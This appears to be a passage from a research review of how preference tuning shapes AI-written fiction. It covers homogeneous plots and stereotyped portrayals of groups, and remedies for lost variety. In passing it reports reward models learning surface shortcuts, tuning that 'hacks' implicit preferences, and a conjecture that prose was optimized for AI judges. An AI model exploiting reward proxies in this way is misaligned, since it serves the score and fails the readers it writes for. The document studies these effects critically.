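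Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward models. At first they used human stories as the preferred answers and machine stories as the rejected ones, and accuracy stayed below 30%. They suspect the model had learned to spot surface differences in the language and ignored the quality of the story. They switched to about 100,000 pairs of several kinds. In one kind, two models continued the same story, but only one could see what the human author had written next. The best resulting model scored 75.0%.

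Even this model may have learned a shortcut. Sentence length varied more in the stories it scored highest than in the stories labeled best, by about 12% on a standard measure. In the stories ArmoRM scored highest, the same measure was about 24% lower than in the stories labeled best. No annotator was asked about variation in sentence length.

### GPT's high marks for nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how far a model's literary judgments can differ from a reader's. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, he started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly strange versions by adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and had GPT models rate each one out of 10 for literary quality.

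The models consistently gave the nonsense higher ratings, even with reasoning switched on. One of the most extreme versions, which got a high rating, includes "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig found the effect in OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how the models rated the argument, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

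Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who wasn't involved, doubts that people are very different from the models. Having people rate the same sentences would settle that. The results for later models are also harder to interpret. After Heilig published a first round of tests in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognize them.

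Heilig also conjectures that OpenAI optimized GPT-5's prose to appeal to other language models rather than human readers. His ratings don't establish this, because they only show what GPT models rate highly when they act as judges. To connect those ratings with GPT-5's writing, we would need to know that OpenAI used such judges to train it on fiction, and that changing the judge changed the prose.

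The tests also used sentences that hardly anyone would write. On pairs of ordinary Reddit stories, GPT-4.1 agreed with readers 70% of the time, so a model can judge what people like reasonably well and still fail badly on strange text. These failures could still matter in training, because reinforcement learning pushes a model toward whatever scores highest, including text no person would write. But Heilig varied the wording and not the plot, so his results are much more relevant to purple prose than to hopeful endings.

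### Experts and other readers

Even if raters did choose these stories, other readers might not have. According to Xia and colleagues, a 2024 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues found that language models' stories were three to ten times less likely than professional writers' to pass experts' evaluations, though those models are now well out of date. *Technologies of Literature* describes a study from the same year in which non-experts rated poems on preselected qualities such as atmosphere and creativity. They generally preferred AI poems in the style of famous poets to human-written ones.

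One study used poems and the other used stories, and they asked different questions, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to expertise. The poetry result fits West and Potts' finding that readers preferred pleasant poems and cared little about originality. If paid raters are closer to those readers than to professional writers, preference tuning could produce stories that raters like but critics find disappointing.

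Reward models provide some indirect evidence. Fein and colleagues tested their best model, trained on Reddit votes, on five benchmarks that Chakrabarty and colleagues released in 2025, which rely heavily on experts' judgments. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them, where guessing would get 50%, and 67% on the fifth. In the other direction, a reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues built from writers' edits scored 24.0% on Xia and colleagues' test, about the same as guessing.

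A model that has learned one group's choices can be almost useless for predicting another's. But the two groups also judged different kinds of text. The 2025 benchmarks mostly compare edited drafts of machine writing, while LitBench compares complete stories by people. Someone would have to give both groups the same stories to tell whether the judges or the texts explain the poor predictions.

### How to test endings and morals separately

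None of these datasets isolates a hopeful ending, a clear moral or a tidy plot as the reason for a preference. Two Reddit stories can differ in many other ways, including their jokes and punctuation. Xia and colleagues came closer by having a model rewrite only the final scene of a human story, but they always labeled the rewritten version as worse. A reward model trained on those pairs could learn to prefer human endings, or endings that match the preceding prose, regardless of how hopeful they are.

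A better experiment would start with a few hundred stories, half with hopeful endings and half with bleak ones. One writer would give each story a second ending of the opposite kind, with the same length and quality of prose. An added ending may fit less well than the one the author planned, which could lead raters to prefer the original. Because half of the original endings are hopeful and half are bleak, that preference would roughly cancel out.

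Morals are easier to test, because an editor can delete the sentence that states one, such as the farmer's thought that "no field is worth a life". To test tidiness, the writer could resolve a subplot in one version and leave it open in the other. Raters would see two versions that differ in one of these respects, in random order and without knowing who wrote them.

The experiment would need to detect fairly small preferences, because tuning can amplify them into strong defaults. If raters chose the hopeful version 55% of the time, researchers would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. They would need more if several comparisons used the same story or the same rater.

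Showing the same pairs of stories to paid raters, experts and ordinary readers, and scoring them with several reward models, would show where a preference enters. If raters are split evenly but the reward model scores hopeful stories much higher, the preference came from something else in the data. If raters favor hope only when they have instructions about harmlessness, the preference came from the instructions. If raters choose the hopeful version with no instructions at all, they did want these stories, at least when considering each one individually.

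## Do the same defaults shape stories about real groups of people?

When a user names only a real group, for example by asking for a Norwegian story or a story about an older adult, the model has to invent the rest of the character's life. Critics make three separate claims about the results: that the details are stereotyped (the Norwegian lives by a fjord), that everyone gets the same plot, and that different groups get different plots (a young person solves a problem, while an old person needs to be rescued from it). Any of these could be true of a model without the others, and tuning could cause only some of them.

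### One plot for 236 countries

The claim about a shared plot comes mainly from *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*. In January 2025, Rettberg and Wigers used gpt-4o-mini to generate 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in total, with prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential American story". They included the word "potential" because without it the model had often summarized existing novels.

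In the typical American story, a woman comes home to her small town after stressful years in the city. A neighbor tells her that people are leaving, or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organizes a community event, the town regains pride in its past, and she decides to stay. In a story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the village's traditions, so the main character organizes a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. In some Indian stories, the main character leaves the village to get an education, but in many of those they come back.

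Rettberg and Wigers closely read the stories from four countries. Of the 50 American titles, 23 begin with "The Last Train", and the trains almost always take people away. The plot resembles that of Hallmark's television films. Rettberg and Wigers cite a newspaper analysis which found that about 40% of these films involve a return to the heroine's small hometown. The films are romances, though, and the generated stories contain almost no romance.

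Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines". A young woman, often named Freya, meets a forest spirit who warns her that the village and nature are out of balance, and she brings the villagers together to put this right. Freya is a very rare name in Norway today. The best-known Norwegian folktales have almost the opposite plot. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves an oppressive family, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going home.

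The Palestinian and Israeli stories use this plot in the setting of a war. Characters in both sets respond to hostility with festivals, artworks and storytelling, and both sets are full of olive trees. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, and the villagers paint murals and hold vigils until a peace agreement lets them return. But in another, Israeli soldiers advance with raised batons on a group of boys who have been laughing and joking, and the conflict is still going on at the end. The Israeli stories have no enemy comparable to these soldiers. The threat comes from masked vandals, or from a developer who wants to replace an olive grove with hotels, and many of the main characters have an Arab parent or friend.

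The study covers one small model and essentially one prompt. Rettberg and Wigers sampled stories from many other countries and used word counts to survey the rest, but they didn't count how many of the 11,800 follow the plot. They also ask whether their prompt caused the sameness, which is plausible because a request for a national story may suggest heritage and tradition whichever nation it names. The 50 stories they generated without a nationality could help test this, but the article doesn't describe their plots. Hamilton and Mimno's prompts named no country and still produced lighthouses and quiet villages, so naming a nationality probably doesn't explain the setting, though it could still explain the festivals.

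Rettberg and Wigers think the blandness probably comes both from averaging over the training data and from deliberate filtering and alignment. They had no base model for comparison, and they mistakenly describe gpt-4o-mini as one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models when explaining how it was tuned.

### Who needs help?

Studies of age, ethnicity and nationality have examined which characters solve problems and which receive help. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (*Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, 2026) collected 594 stories from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt asked for a story on one of 22 everyday topics, such as online banking or making friends, written "for" an older adult, a younger adult or simply a person. Claude Opus 5.5 then estimated the main character's age and recorded who helped and who solved the central problem.

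In stories about "a person", the character was usually young. The median age was 30, compared with 23 in the younger-adult stories and 72 in the older-adult ones. Only 6% of the characters in the "a person" stories were between 40 and 59. Younger characters helped the main character in about 55% of the older-adult stories, while people of the same age helped in only 8%. In one, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad".

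The older characters still often solved the central problem themselves. They did so in 46% of their stories, compared with 57% for younger characters, and the gap could be due to chance. The clearer difference is that the older characters' stories present success in an ordinary ambition as a triumph over being old. In the line that gives the study its title, for example, Margaret wants a new career "despite her age".

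Older models divided the roles more sharply. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude cast a character called Juan as the struggling student 1,380 times and as the star student once. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) found that a character called Sarah was the high-performing helper in about half of the learning stories she appeared in. The 2024 version of *Laissez-Faire Harms* adds that the helper, who typically has a name common among white Americans, also gets the credit when the other character succeeds.

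Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, searched the 500,000 stories that Shieh and colleagues had collected for characters' nationalities. Characters with minoritized nationalities were over fifty times as likely to have the subordinate role as the dominant one. Some of that ratio comes from the prompts. A typical one asks for "an American star student who mentors a struggling student", so a character from another country will usually be the struggling student.

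To address this problem, Nguyen and colleagues generated another 292,500 stories with GPT-4.1 Nano, replacing "American" with each of 195 nationalities. They report that the bias toward the United States persisted, though it was stronger when the prompt said "American". Only 172 of the new stories, about 1 in 1,700, mentioned a character from a second country, so this check relies on very few cases.

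Recent evidence on gender concerns wording more than plot. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,873 bedtime stories by 16 models, some told to a son and others to a daughter. Stories for sons used 8.5% more words associated with agency, such as ability and assertiveness, and 6.7% fewer associated with warmth and relationships. A 150-word story would have about 5.2 agency words for a son and 4.8 for a daughter. The difference is reliable across models, but few parents would notice it in one story. The counts include every character's words and actions, so they can't show whether the heroines needed more rescuing. An earlier study, *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful* (2024), reported more mentors and helpers around GPT-4's heroines.

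### Struggle, growth and acceptance

Models also produce life stories outside fiction, for example when researchers ask them to answer as a particular kind of person. Nguyen and colleagues mention that the US Department of Homeland Security has tested generated refugee personas for training immigration officers. Personas whose troubles always work out would prepare officers poorly for that job.

For *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a Mixtral model to imagine being a person with a disability and introduce themselves on social media. Some prompts left the disability unspecified, and others named autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. The researchers compared the resulting 1,080 posts with 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people. By a standard word-based measure, between 96% and 99.7% of each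 model's posts were positive, whereas 53% of the Reddit posts were negative.

The generated posts also tended to follow a plot in which the writer describes a challenge, grows through it and reaches acceptance, as in Gemini's "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents". Many of the Reddit posts describe exhaustion without resolution. When the researchers asked the same models to write as just "a person", the plot largely disappeared, and the posts listed the events of a pleasant day, such as yoga, laundry and homemade pasta. Work and entertainment were more prominent in these posts than in the disabled personas' posts.

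The comparison with Reddit probably exaggerates how unrealistic the models are, because people often turn to a support forum when something has gone wrong, while a request to introduce yourself on social media invites cheerfulness from anyone. But this difference doesn't easily explain why a classifier trained to detect signs of depression found none in any of GPT-4o mini's posts, including the 60 it was supposed to write as a depressed person.

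The comparison with "a person" is more informative about plot, because the same models wrote both sets and both were overwhelmingly positive. When the person was disabled, the story changed from having a nice day to overcoming an obstacle. Bombieri and colleagues identified this arc by reading the posts, and they don't report how many follow it. But *Marked Personas* (2023) had found a similar pattern in GPT stories about other groups. Words such as "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard" distinguished stories about ethnic minorities, especially women of color, while "town" and "shop" distinguished stories about groups that writers usually leave unmarked.

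Some groups may also get a narrower range of stories. *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (2024) found that ChatGPT's texts about African, Asian or Hispanic Americans were more alike than its texts about White Americans. Averages across all stories might therefore understate how much variety tuning removes from stories about some groups.

### Does a bare prompt invite a stereotype?

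One could argue in the models' defense that the prompts lead to these results. If "Norwegian" is the only information in a request, the user presumably wants a recognizably Norwegian story, and many human writers would include a fjord too.

This is a good reply to some complaints about details, but it doesn't excuse wrong details. In *TALES* (2025), people from communities across India judged that 88% of 540 generated stories misrepresented their cultures in some way. More context can help. *Insidious by Design* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, given only the name of Sioux McKenna, a South African academic, put her in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna was logged in to her own account, it described a researcher in Makhanda who drinks rooibos tea and works on students' theses. This is one case, and ChatGPT had information about the real McKenna, so it shows that a default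 can be replaced, but not how much context that usually takes.

The reply is less convincing for plots. Wanting a story to be recognizably Norwegian doesn't explain why it should have the same plot as a story from Ghana, and a story with a blind narrator doesn't have to be about a journey toward acceptance. According to *Unequal Voices* (2025), a study of queer characters, a model may reasonably write about misgendering when the prompt is about discrimination. The concern is that characters from marginalized groups get only a few kinds of story, while others get the full range of human experience.

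Sojib and colleagues partly meet the objection by giving every age group the same topics. But "a story about online banking for an older adult" can also mean a story for an older person to read. A model that understood it that way might include a patient grandson to help teach the reader how to use a bank's website. The bedtime stories avoid this problem, since the son or daughter is clearly the listener and nothing suggests that the story should depend on the child's gender. The stories for sons and daughters still differed, but only slightly.

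A better test would mention the group in passing, within a premise that already supplies a plot. The farmer who refuses to leave his land could be deaf in one version, seventy in another and Norwegian in a third, with the rest of the premise unchanged. If only the deaf farmer learns to accept his loss, a vague prompt can't explain the difference.

### Which of these patterns come from tuning?

Rettberg and Wigers, and Sojib, Muthukumarana, Bombieri, Nguyen and their colleagues, did not compare base models with tuned versions of the same models, so their results can't tie any of the three claims to preference tuning. Other evidence bears on each claim indirectly.

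Language models can write stereotyped characters without preference tuning. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites an early study of GPT-3, which found that its stories described feminine characters mainly by their appearance and associated masculine characters with power. A later study found that ChatGPT put too many women in some stereotypically female jobs but also in some stereotypically male ones, perhaps because of efforts to avoid bias. Tuning may therefore have reversed some stereotypes and left others unchanged, though the two studies measured different things.

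Li and colleagues' experiment offers a closer parallel to the shared plot. The DPO stage removed most of the remaining difference in emotional charge between continuations of magazine, workshop and amateur stories. A model that responds less to the story it is continuing might well respond less to a nationality too. But the result concerns tone rather than plot, and the groups compared were kinds of writer rather than nationalities.

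There is least evidence that preference tuning gives different groups different plots. RLHF gave text about every racial and religious group a positive tone, which could help explain why all the personas are so cheerful, but not why only the disabled ones overcome something. Bombieri and colleagues suspect that efforts to remove negative bias have overcorrected. A review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), warns that post-training can make portrayals of groups one-dimensional, but the studies it cites for this mostly concern survey opinions.

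### People as they are or as they ought to be

Researchers have compared base and tuned models on a related task, predicting what people will do. If tuning teaches models how people ought to behave, tuned models should make worse predictions when people don't behave that way.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of open models, each with a base and a tuned model, on 10,050 decisions people made in games played over several rounds. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value with each round of delay. The researchers gave each model the history of the game and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "accept" and "reject". They then checked which model's probabilities in each pair correlated better with people's decisions.

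The base model won 213 of 235 valid comparisons. It still won about five times as often as the tuned model when both received identical prompts, so chat format didn't fully explain the difference. But the tuned models did better when there was no history to consider. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In the bargaining game, they won 61 to 32 on the first round but lost 82 to 4 on later rounds.

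The researchers conclude that tuned models expect people to follow norms, and so fail to anticipate grudges, bluffs and retaliation. The evidence that tuned models predict worse is strong, but this explanation is less secure. The norm they measured was the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In single-round games, tuned models' predictions were closer to it than base models'. But in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which is unlikely to be how raters would want people to behave. Predictions close to the equilibrium therefore suggest that tuned models expect people to be rational, which is different from expecting them to be kind.

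Reading predictions from token probabilities may also put tuned models at a disadvantage. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that tuned models predict people much better when they state percentages in words. This can't be the whole explanation, since the tuned models made the better predictions on single-round games even with token probabilities.

Hu and colleagues tested models on 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas and other choices. Each model predicted the share of people who chose each answer, scoring 100 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better than assuming that every answer was equally popular. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more, and tuning made predictions worse when opinion was split almost evenly.

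That pattern looks more like a loss of variety than a rosy view of human nature. A model that puts most of its probability on one answer will do badly when people are divided, whether or not the answer is admirable. Hu and colleagues found that the models predicted manipulative attitudes and belief in conspiracies very poorly, which would fit an idealized view of people. But the models were also poor at predicting which jokes people found funny. This part of the analysis covers only the five best models, all of them tuned.

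Base models are also not better at describing people in general. The best tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41 overall, compared with 16 for the best base model, and tuning usually helped models with more than 10 billion parameters. We can say at most that tuned models tend to predict too much agreement and underestimate how much people's choices depend on their earlier interactions with each other. Both studies compare base models with finished ones, so neither isolates the effect of preference tuning.

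## Can the defaults be changed?

A user who doesn't want the deaf farmer to end up accepting his loss can say so in the prompt. This takes almost no effort and works with any model. Changing how a model picks its words requires access to its probabilities, and retraining it requires the weights and a budget. Some remedies change the typical story, while others add variety and may leave the typical ending unchanged.

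### Asking for a particular plot

Tian and colleagues tried two ways of putting more plot into GPT-4's instructions. The first aimed at suspense and was tested with three versions of a story. In the plain version, GPT-4 wrote an outline and expanded it into a story. In the second, the prompt defined the point of no return, the major setback and the climax, and GPT-4 had to mark each one in its outline. In the third, the setback and climax came from a human plot. Annotators then ranked the three stories.

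The plain version was the most suspenseful 7.9% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the version in which GPT-4 planned its own turning points. Tian and colleagues describe this as an improvement of over 40%, but that is the gap between the two win rates, not a 40% increase in suspense. The version with human turning points did about as well (46.1%), although these sometimes interrupted GPT-4's story and made the plot illogical.

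The second experiment is more relevant to endings. The prompt named one of the seven story arcs, gave the number of rises and falls, and described the main character's situation at the beginning and end, but GPT-4 often wrote stories that followed a different arc.

| Requested arc | Ends | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Riches to rags | Low | 33% |
| Cinderella | High | 33% |
| Double man in a hole | High | 54% |
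| Rags to riches | High | 57% |
| Oedipus | Low | 64% |
| Icarus | Low | 67% |
| Man in a hole | High | 71% |

GPT-4 could write an unhappy ending on request. It succeeded at Oedipus and Icarus about two times in three but mostly failed at Riches to rags, the arc of the farmer and the flood. If a user had requested arcs in the same proportions as the films, successful Riches to rags and Oedipus stories would make up about 11% of the total (0.146 × 0.33 + 0.093 × 0.64). That is well above GPT-4's default of 3% but less than half of the films' 24%.

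Annotators also judged which of two sets of stories was more varied. They chose the set with requested arcs 68% of the time and the plain set 23% of the time, and the difference is the 45% gain that Tian and colleagues report. These percentages fit 15 wins, 5 losses and 2 ties, so the experiment was small. Requesting arcs made the themes and conflicts more varied but not the settings, for which annotators chose each set 32% of the time. Some of the extra variety came from the instructions, because each one specified a different kind of plot.

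In interviews afterwards, one annotator complained that the stories never put their characters at real risk and often settled conflicts through "community effort". An annotator was pleasantly surprised by a story written to a requested arc, in which Tom follows a woman in white through a burning manor and realizes she is leading him to his death.

These results come from a 2023 model, and newer models may follow such requests better. For example, GPT-5 planned very different stories when told to be hopeful or cynical. But the user has to know what to ask for, and a user who always asks for a tragedy may get the same tragedy every time.

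### Asking for several stories at once

Zhang and colleagues designed verbalized sampling to counter the effects of raters' preference for familiar text. The prompt tells the model to sample five answers at random from the full range of possible answers and to give the probability of each. A stricter version asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10. The user then picks one of the answers and doesn't have to specify a plot beforehand.

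Zhang and colleagues reason that tuning makes a model give the most typical response to each kind of request. By their reasoning, a request for a story gets one stereotyped story, while a request for several stories with their probabilities gets a distribution, which may resemble what the model learned in pretraining. They tested this by asking for the names of US states. Direct requests repeatedly produced a few states, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the states, they closely matched how often each name appears in a public pretraining dataset.

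In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did and raised people's ratings by 25.7%. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The two larger models that Zhang and colleagues tested gained more than their two smaller counterparts. The main drawback is that the model has to generate five stories when the user may want only one, and quality drops if the prompt asks for too many at once.

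Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Zhang and colleagues' method with a plain request for many answers and finds it about the same or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 77.6% with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively. But listing answers to simple questions differs from writing fiction, and Zhang and colleagues found that their method did better than plain lists on stories. There is good evidence that asking for several stories at once adds variety, but how much the probabilities contribute is disputed. Neither study tested whether the additional stories have different endings.

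### Banning a favorite name

A user who is tired of Elara can forbid the name. To find out whether another name takes its place, Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, with prompts that asked for five pictured objects to appear in order. They measured the probability that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name:

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

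where cᵢ is the number of characters with name i and N is the number of named characters. They separated names that were already a model's favorites, which had at least a 2% share before any remedy, from names that became common afterwards. The last column of the table gives the share of characters in English stories whose first name appears in US birth-name records.

| Remedy | Share a favorite name | Share a new name | Real names |
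|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban the model's top 20 names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| A reviewer model requests changes | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Track names and reject common ones | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

New names only partly replaced the banned ones. The ban reduced matches on favorite names by almost 7 percentage points, while matches on new names rose by a little over 1. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect and conclude that fixed lists "merely displace concentration". Their averages support a weaker conclusion, because total matches fell from 7.3% to 1.6%.

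The replacement names were often strange. Gemma 3 27B switched from Tiber to Hemlock, and the share of real names fell by more than half in English and from 43% to 9% in German. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters, but when the prompt listed names to avoid, it began naming characters and used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times. Its names therefore became more repetitive. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help.

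The most effective remedy, which Mozo Quesada and colleagues call speculative naming, has the model write the story with placeholders and then propose five sets of names with probabilities, a technique known as verbalized sampling. A program tracks the names used across stories, rejects any set containing one that has become too common, and fills in the most probable set that remains. This uses 3.3 times as many tokens as writing the story normally. Most of the improvement came from the placeholders and verbalized sampling, which reduced matches to 0.8% even without tracking. But these two steps don't take earlier stories into account. In one Qwen model, Elara remained the most common name through all 209 stories until the researchers added the tracker.

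Three readers, one of them the study's first author, compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which remedy had produced each one. When a majority agreed on a preference, they found the names from speculative naming more natural than the default names in 6 of 8 comparisons, but the default stories more creative in 7 of 10. Both results could be due to chance.

A program can replace a character's name without changing the story's events, but it can't replace a lighthouse without changing them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues expect that banning "shimmer" would lead to more "glimmer", but leave that test to future work. They also found that, whatever the characters' names were, stories written without the pictured objects were more alike than stories written with them (average similarity 0.31 versus 0.27). Giving a model something specific to write about may therefore do more to vary its plots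 than banning the words it overuses.

### Letting the base model guide the tuned one

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make a model's word choices less predictable. But Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that tuned models still gave similar answers at high temperatures. Peeperkorn and colleagues tried a more selective method called conformative decoding, which uses the base model to choose which of the less likely words to make more probable.

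At each step, the method finds the smallest set of tokens that covers 95% of the tuned model's probability. It gives each token *w* in this set the score

γ ln p_tuned(*w*) + (1 − γ) ln p_base(*w*),

and excludes all other tokens. The scores are then converted back into probabilities. With γ at 0.5, the value that Peeperkorn and colleagues tested, each token's probability is proportional to the square root of the two models' probabilities multiplied together.

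Suppose a story reaches the words "She opened the door and", and the tuned model gives "smiled" 80% and "froze" 16%, while the base model gives each 20%. The method considers only these two words because they cover 96% of the tuned model's probability. Using the base model as well raises the chance of "froze" from about 17% to 31%. But if the base model gave "screamed" 30% and the tuned model gave it 2%, the method would still never choose it. The method can therefore raise the chance of a word that tuning has made less likely, but not of one that tuning has almost eliminated.

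Peeperkorn and colleagues used the same 53 story ideas as in their comparison of base and tuned models. Variety among stories from the same idea rose in four of the five models, by amounts they call "significant but modest". It did not rise in Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least variety in tuning. Across all the ideas, every model's stories covered more of the range of human stories. Precision stayed the same or rose slightly, but no readers judged the results.

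Applying the formula before removing unlikely tokens added more variety but often produced poor text. The paper also states that a higher γ would increase variety, but in the formula a higher γ gives the tuned model more influence, so other values of γ might not behave as the paper predicts.

The method requires running two models at once, and their developers must have released both, so people who use most commercial models can't apply it. Its effect on tone is unknown. Olmo's base model wrote more emotionally charged stories than its tuned versions, so borrowing from a base model might make stories more emotional as well as more varied.

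### Rewarding rare but good stories

Developers can address the problem during preference tuning. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO method but changed how they choose the pairs. They sample many answers to one prompt and score them with a reward model. Standard DPO would often pair the best answer with the worst. Their method, DivPO, pairs the most unusual answer near the top of the range, as the preferred one, with the most ordinary answer near the bottom, as the rejected one. A setting called ρ determines how far from the top or bottom an answer can be. "Unusual" can mean that the model gave the answer a low probability, that it contains rare words, or that another model judged it to be different.

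"Diverse Preference Optimization" (DivPO) reports, as its main result for fiction, a 74.6% increase in "story diversity" over standard DPO, with a 6.4% drop in reward. However, the models in that test only listed five words that could be used in a story with a given title; they did not write the story. For "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used "witness" in 11 of its 16 lists and used 31 different words in total. The DivPO model used 58 different words, with the same average reward.

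In a second test, an ordinary Llama model turned each list into a one-paragraph story. The gains were much smaller.

| Source of the five words | Different words in the stories | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 766 | 0.161 |
| Standard DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

At the setting that gave the 74.6% increase for lists, the stories used only 15% more distinct words than with DPO. The training affected only the choice of the five words, not the model that wrote the stories. The reward came from ArmoRM, which also selected the training pairs and picked the best of four stories only about half the time in Xia and colleagues' test. The reward is therefore weak evidence that readers would find the stories equally good.

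In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) trained models on stories and included each story's deviation, meaning how much it differs from the other stories for the same prompt, in the training objective. This changed how much each example counted, rather than selecting unusual pairs. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs' creative writing range*, they measured deviation with the cosine distance between embeddings.

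In an invented example, a prompt has six good stories, five set in lighthouses and one in a prison. If the lighthouse stories are 0.1 apart from each other and 0.8 from the prison story, each lighthouse story has an average deviation of 0.24 and the prison story has an average deviation of 0.8. With weights proportional to deviation, the prison story would count more than three times as much as each lighthouse story. VentureBeat's *Midjourney's surprise new research on making LLMs write more creatively* reports that the data came from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. The Decoder describes the resulting texts as more varied without a significant loss of quality.

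Both methods need some stories that are both unusual and good to learn from, and a tuned model may produce very few. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) gets them from the base model. The tuned model rewrites the base model's answers, and filters remove any that are unsafe or don't follow the instructions. The preference pairs favor answers that add something different. The rewriting is the weak point for fiction. GPT-4o added a hopeful turn to a premise that contained none, and a tuned model might do the same to a bleak story while improving its prose.

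Developers can also use human originality as the standard. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than 200,000 human responses and ratings from psychological tests of creativity. The models' outputs scored higher than GPT-4o's in both human and automated evaluations. As with West and Potts' poems, though, more original outputs are not necessarily more varied.

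### Changing the objective or the reward

Under the standard objective, the starting model's most common stories stay the most common even when raters like all the stories equally. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore rescale the rewards so that the tuned model gives substantial probability to all the high-reward answers. For example, if the starting model sets ten times as many stories in lighthouses as in bakeries, the formula for the best possible model implies that adding β ln 10 to each bakery story's reward would make the two equally common. That is an addition of only 0.23 when β is 0.1. The researchers report that their method increased variety while keeping quality high, both in language models and in models that generate chemical structures.

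Another approach is to reward story structure. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) used the critic Tzvetan Todorov's theory that a story has five stages: a stable situation, a disruption, someone's recognition of the disruption, an attempt to repair it, and a new stable situation. A judge model counted the stages in each story, and reinforcement learning rewarded stories that had more of them. A story needed only four stages to get the highest score, so that the reward would not penalize cliffhangers.

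The task was to continue a very short story after changing one event. In one example, Kimmy and her classmates are flying to Paris, and the story is changed so that the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The model trained by imitation (SFT) still had the group looking forward to seeing museums, as in the original story. The model trained with the new reward had searchers find the wreckage on the ocean floor. A different judge model rated the new method's stories as more logical and complete than those produced with SFT or example prompts, and so did human readers in a smaller test.

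This shows that a reward can improve a story's structure without requiring a happy ending. But the stories were only about five sentences long, and the study measured whether events followed from one another, not how varied the endings were.

Two methods from the fall of 2026 try to make variety controllable. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to connect different kinds of answers to explicit markers, and *PRISM* (2026) aims for a model that can produce variety on demand. *PRISM*'s evidence that this also helps later reinforcement learning comes from mathematics and programming.

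The deepest change starts before post-training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes pretraining a model on documents paired with descriptions of their content, then preserving the distribution of those descriptions during post-training. If 5% of the stories had a label such as "rural tragedy", the tuned model should still produce that label about 5% of the time. The paper finds that larger models lose more variety in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes the method attractive for the large models most people use. But it is also the most expensive remedy, because a developer can't add the descriptions to a finished model without more pretraining.

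### More variety, but the same arc

A model can pass most of these tests by varying its words, names and settings while telling the same kind of story. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 machine learning workshop paper, reports that this happens. It finds that the variety of stories' emotional arcs and openings still collapses under training designed to preserve variety. Its preliminary diagnosis is that models "hack" implicit preferences, so training amplifies features nobody meant to reward, much like OpenAI's goblins. The abstract doesn't give the size of the collapse or name the training methods.

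DivPO could make the wording of stories more varied but their endings more alike. In an invented example, the reward model slightly favors hope, so 70% of the high-scoring stories end hopefully, compared with 30% of the low-scoring ones. DivPO prefers the high-scoring story with the rarest wording and rejects the low-scoring story with the most ordinary wording. If rare wording is equally common in hopeful and bleak stories, the preferred story will be hopeful and the rejected one bleak in 49% of pairs, and the reverse will be true in only 9%, so training would push the model toward hopeful endings.

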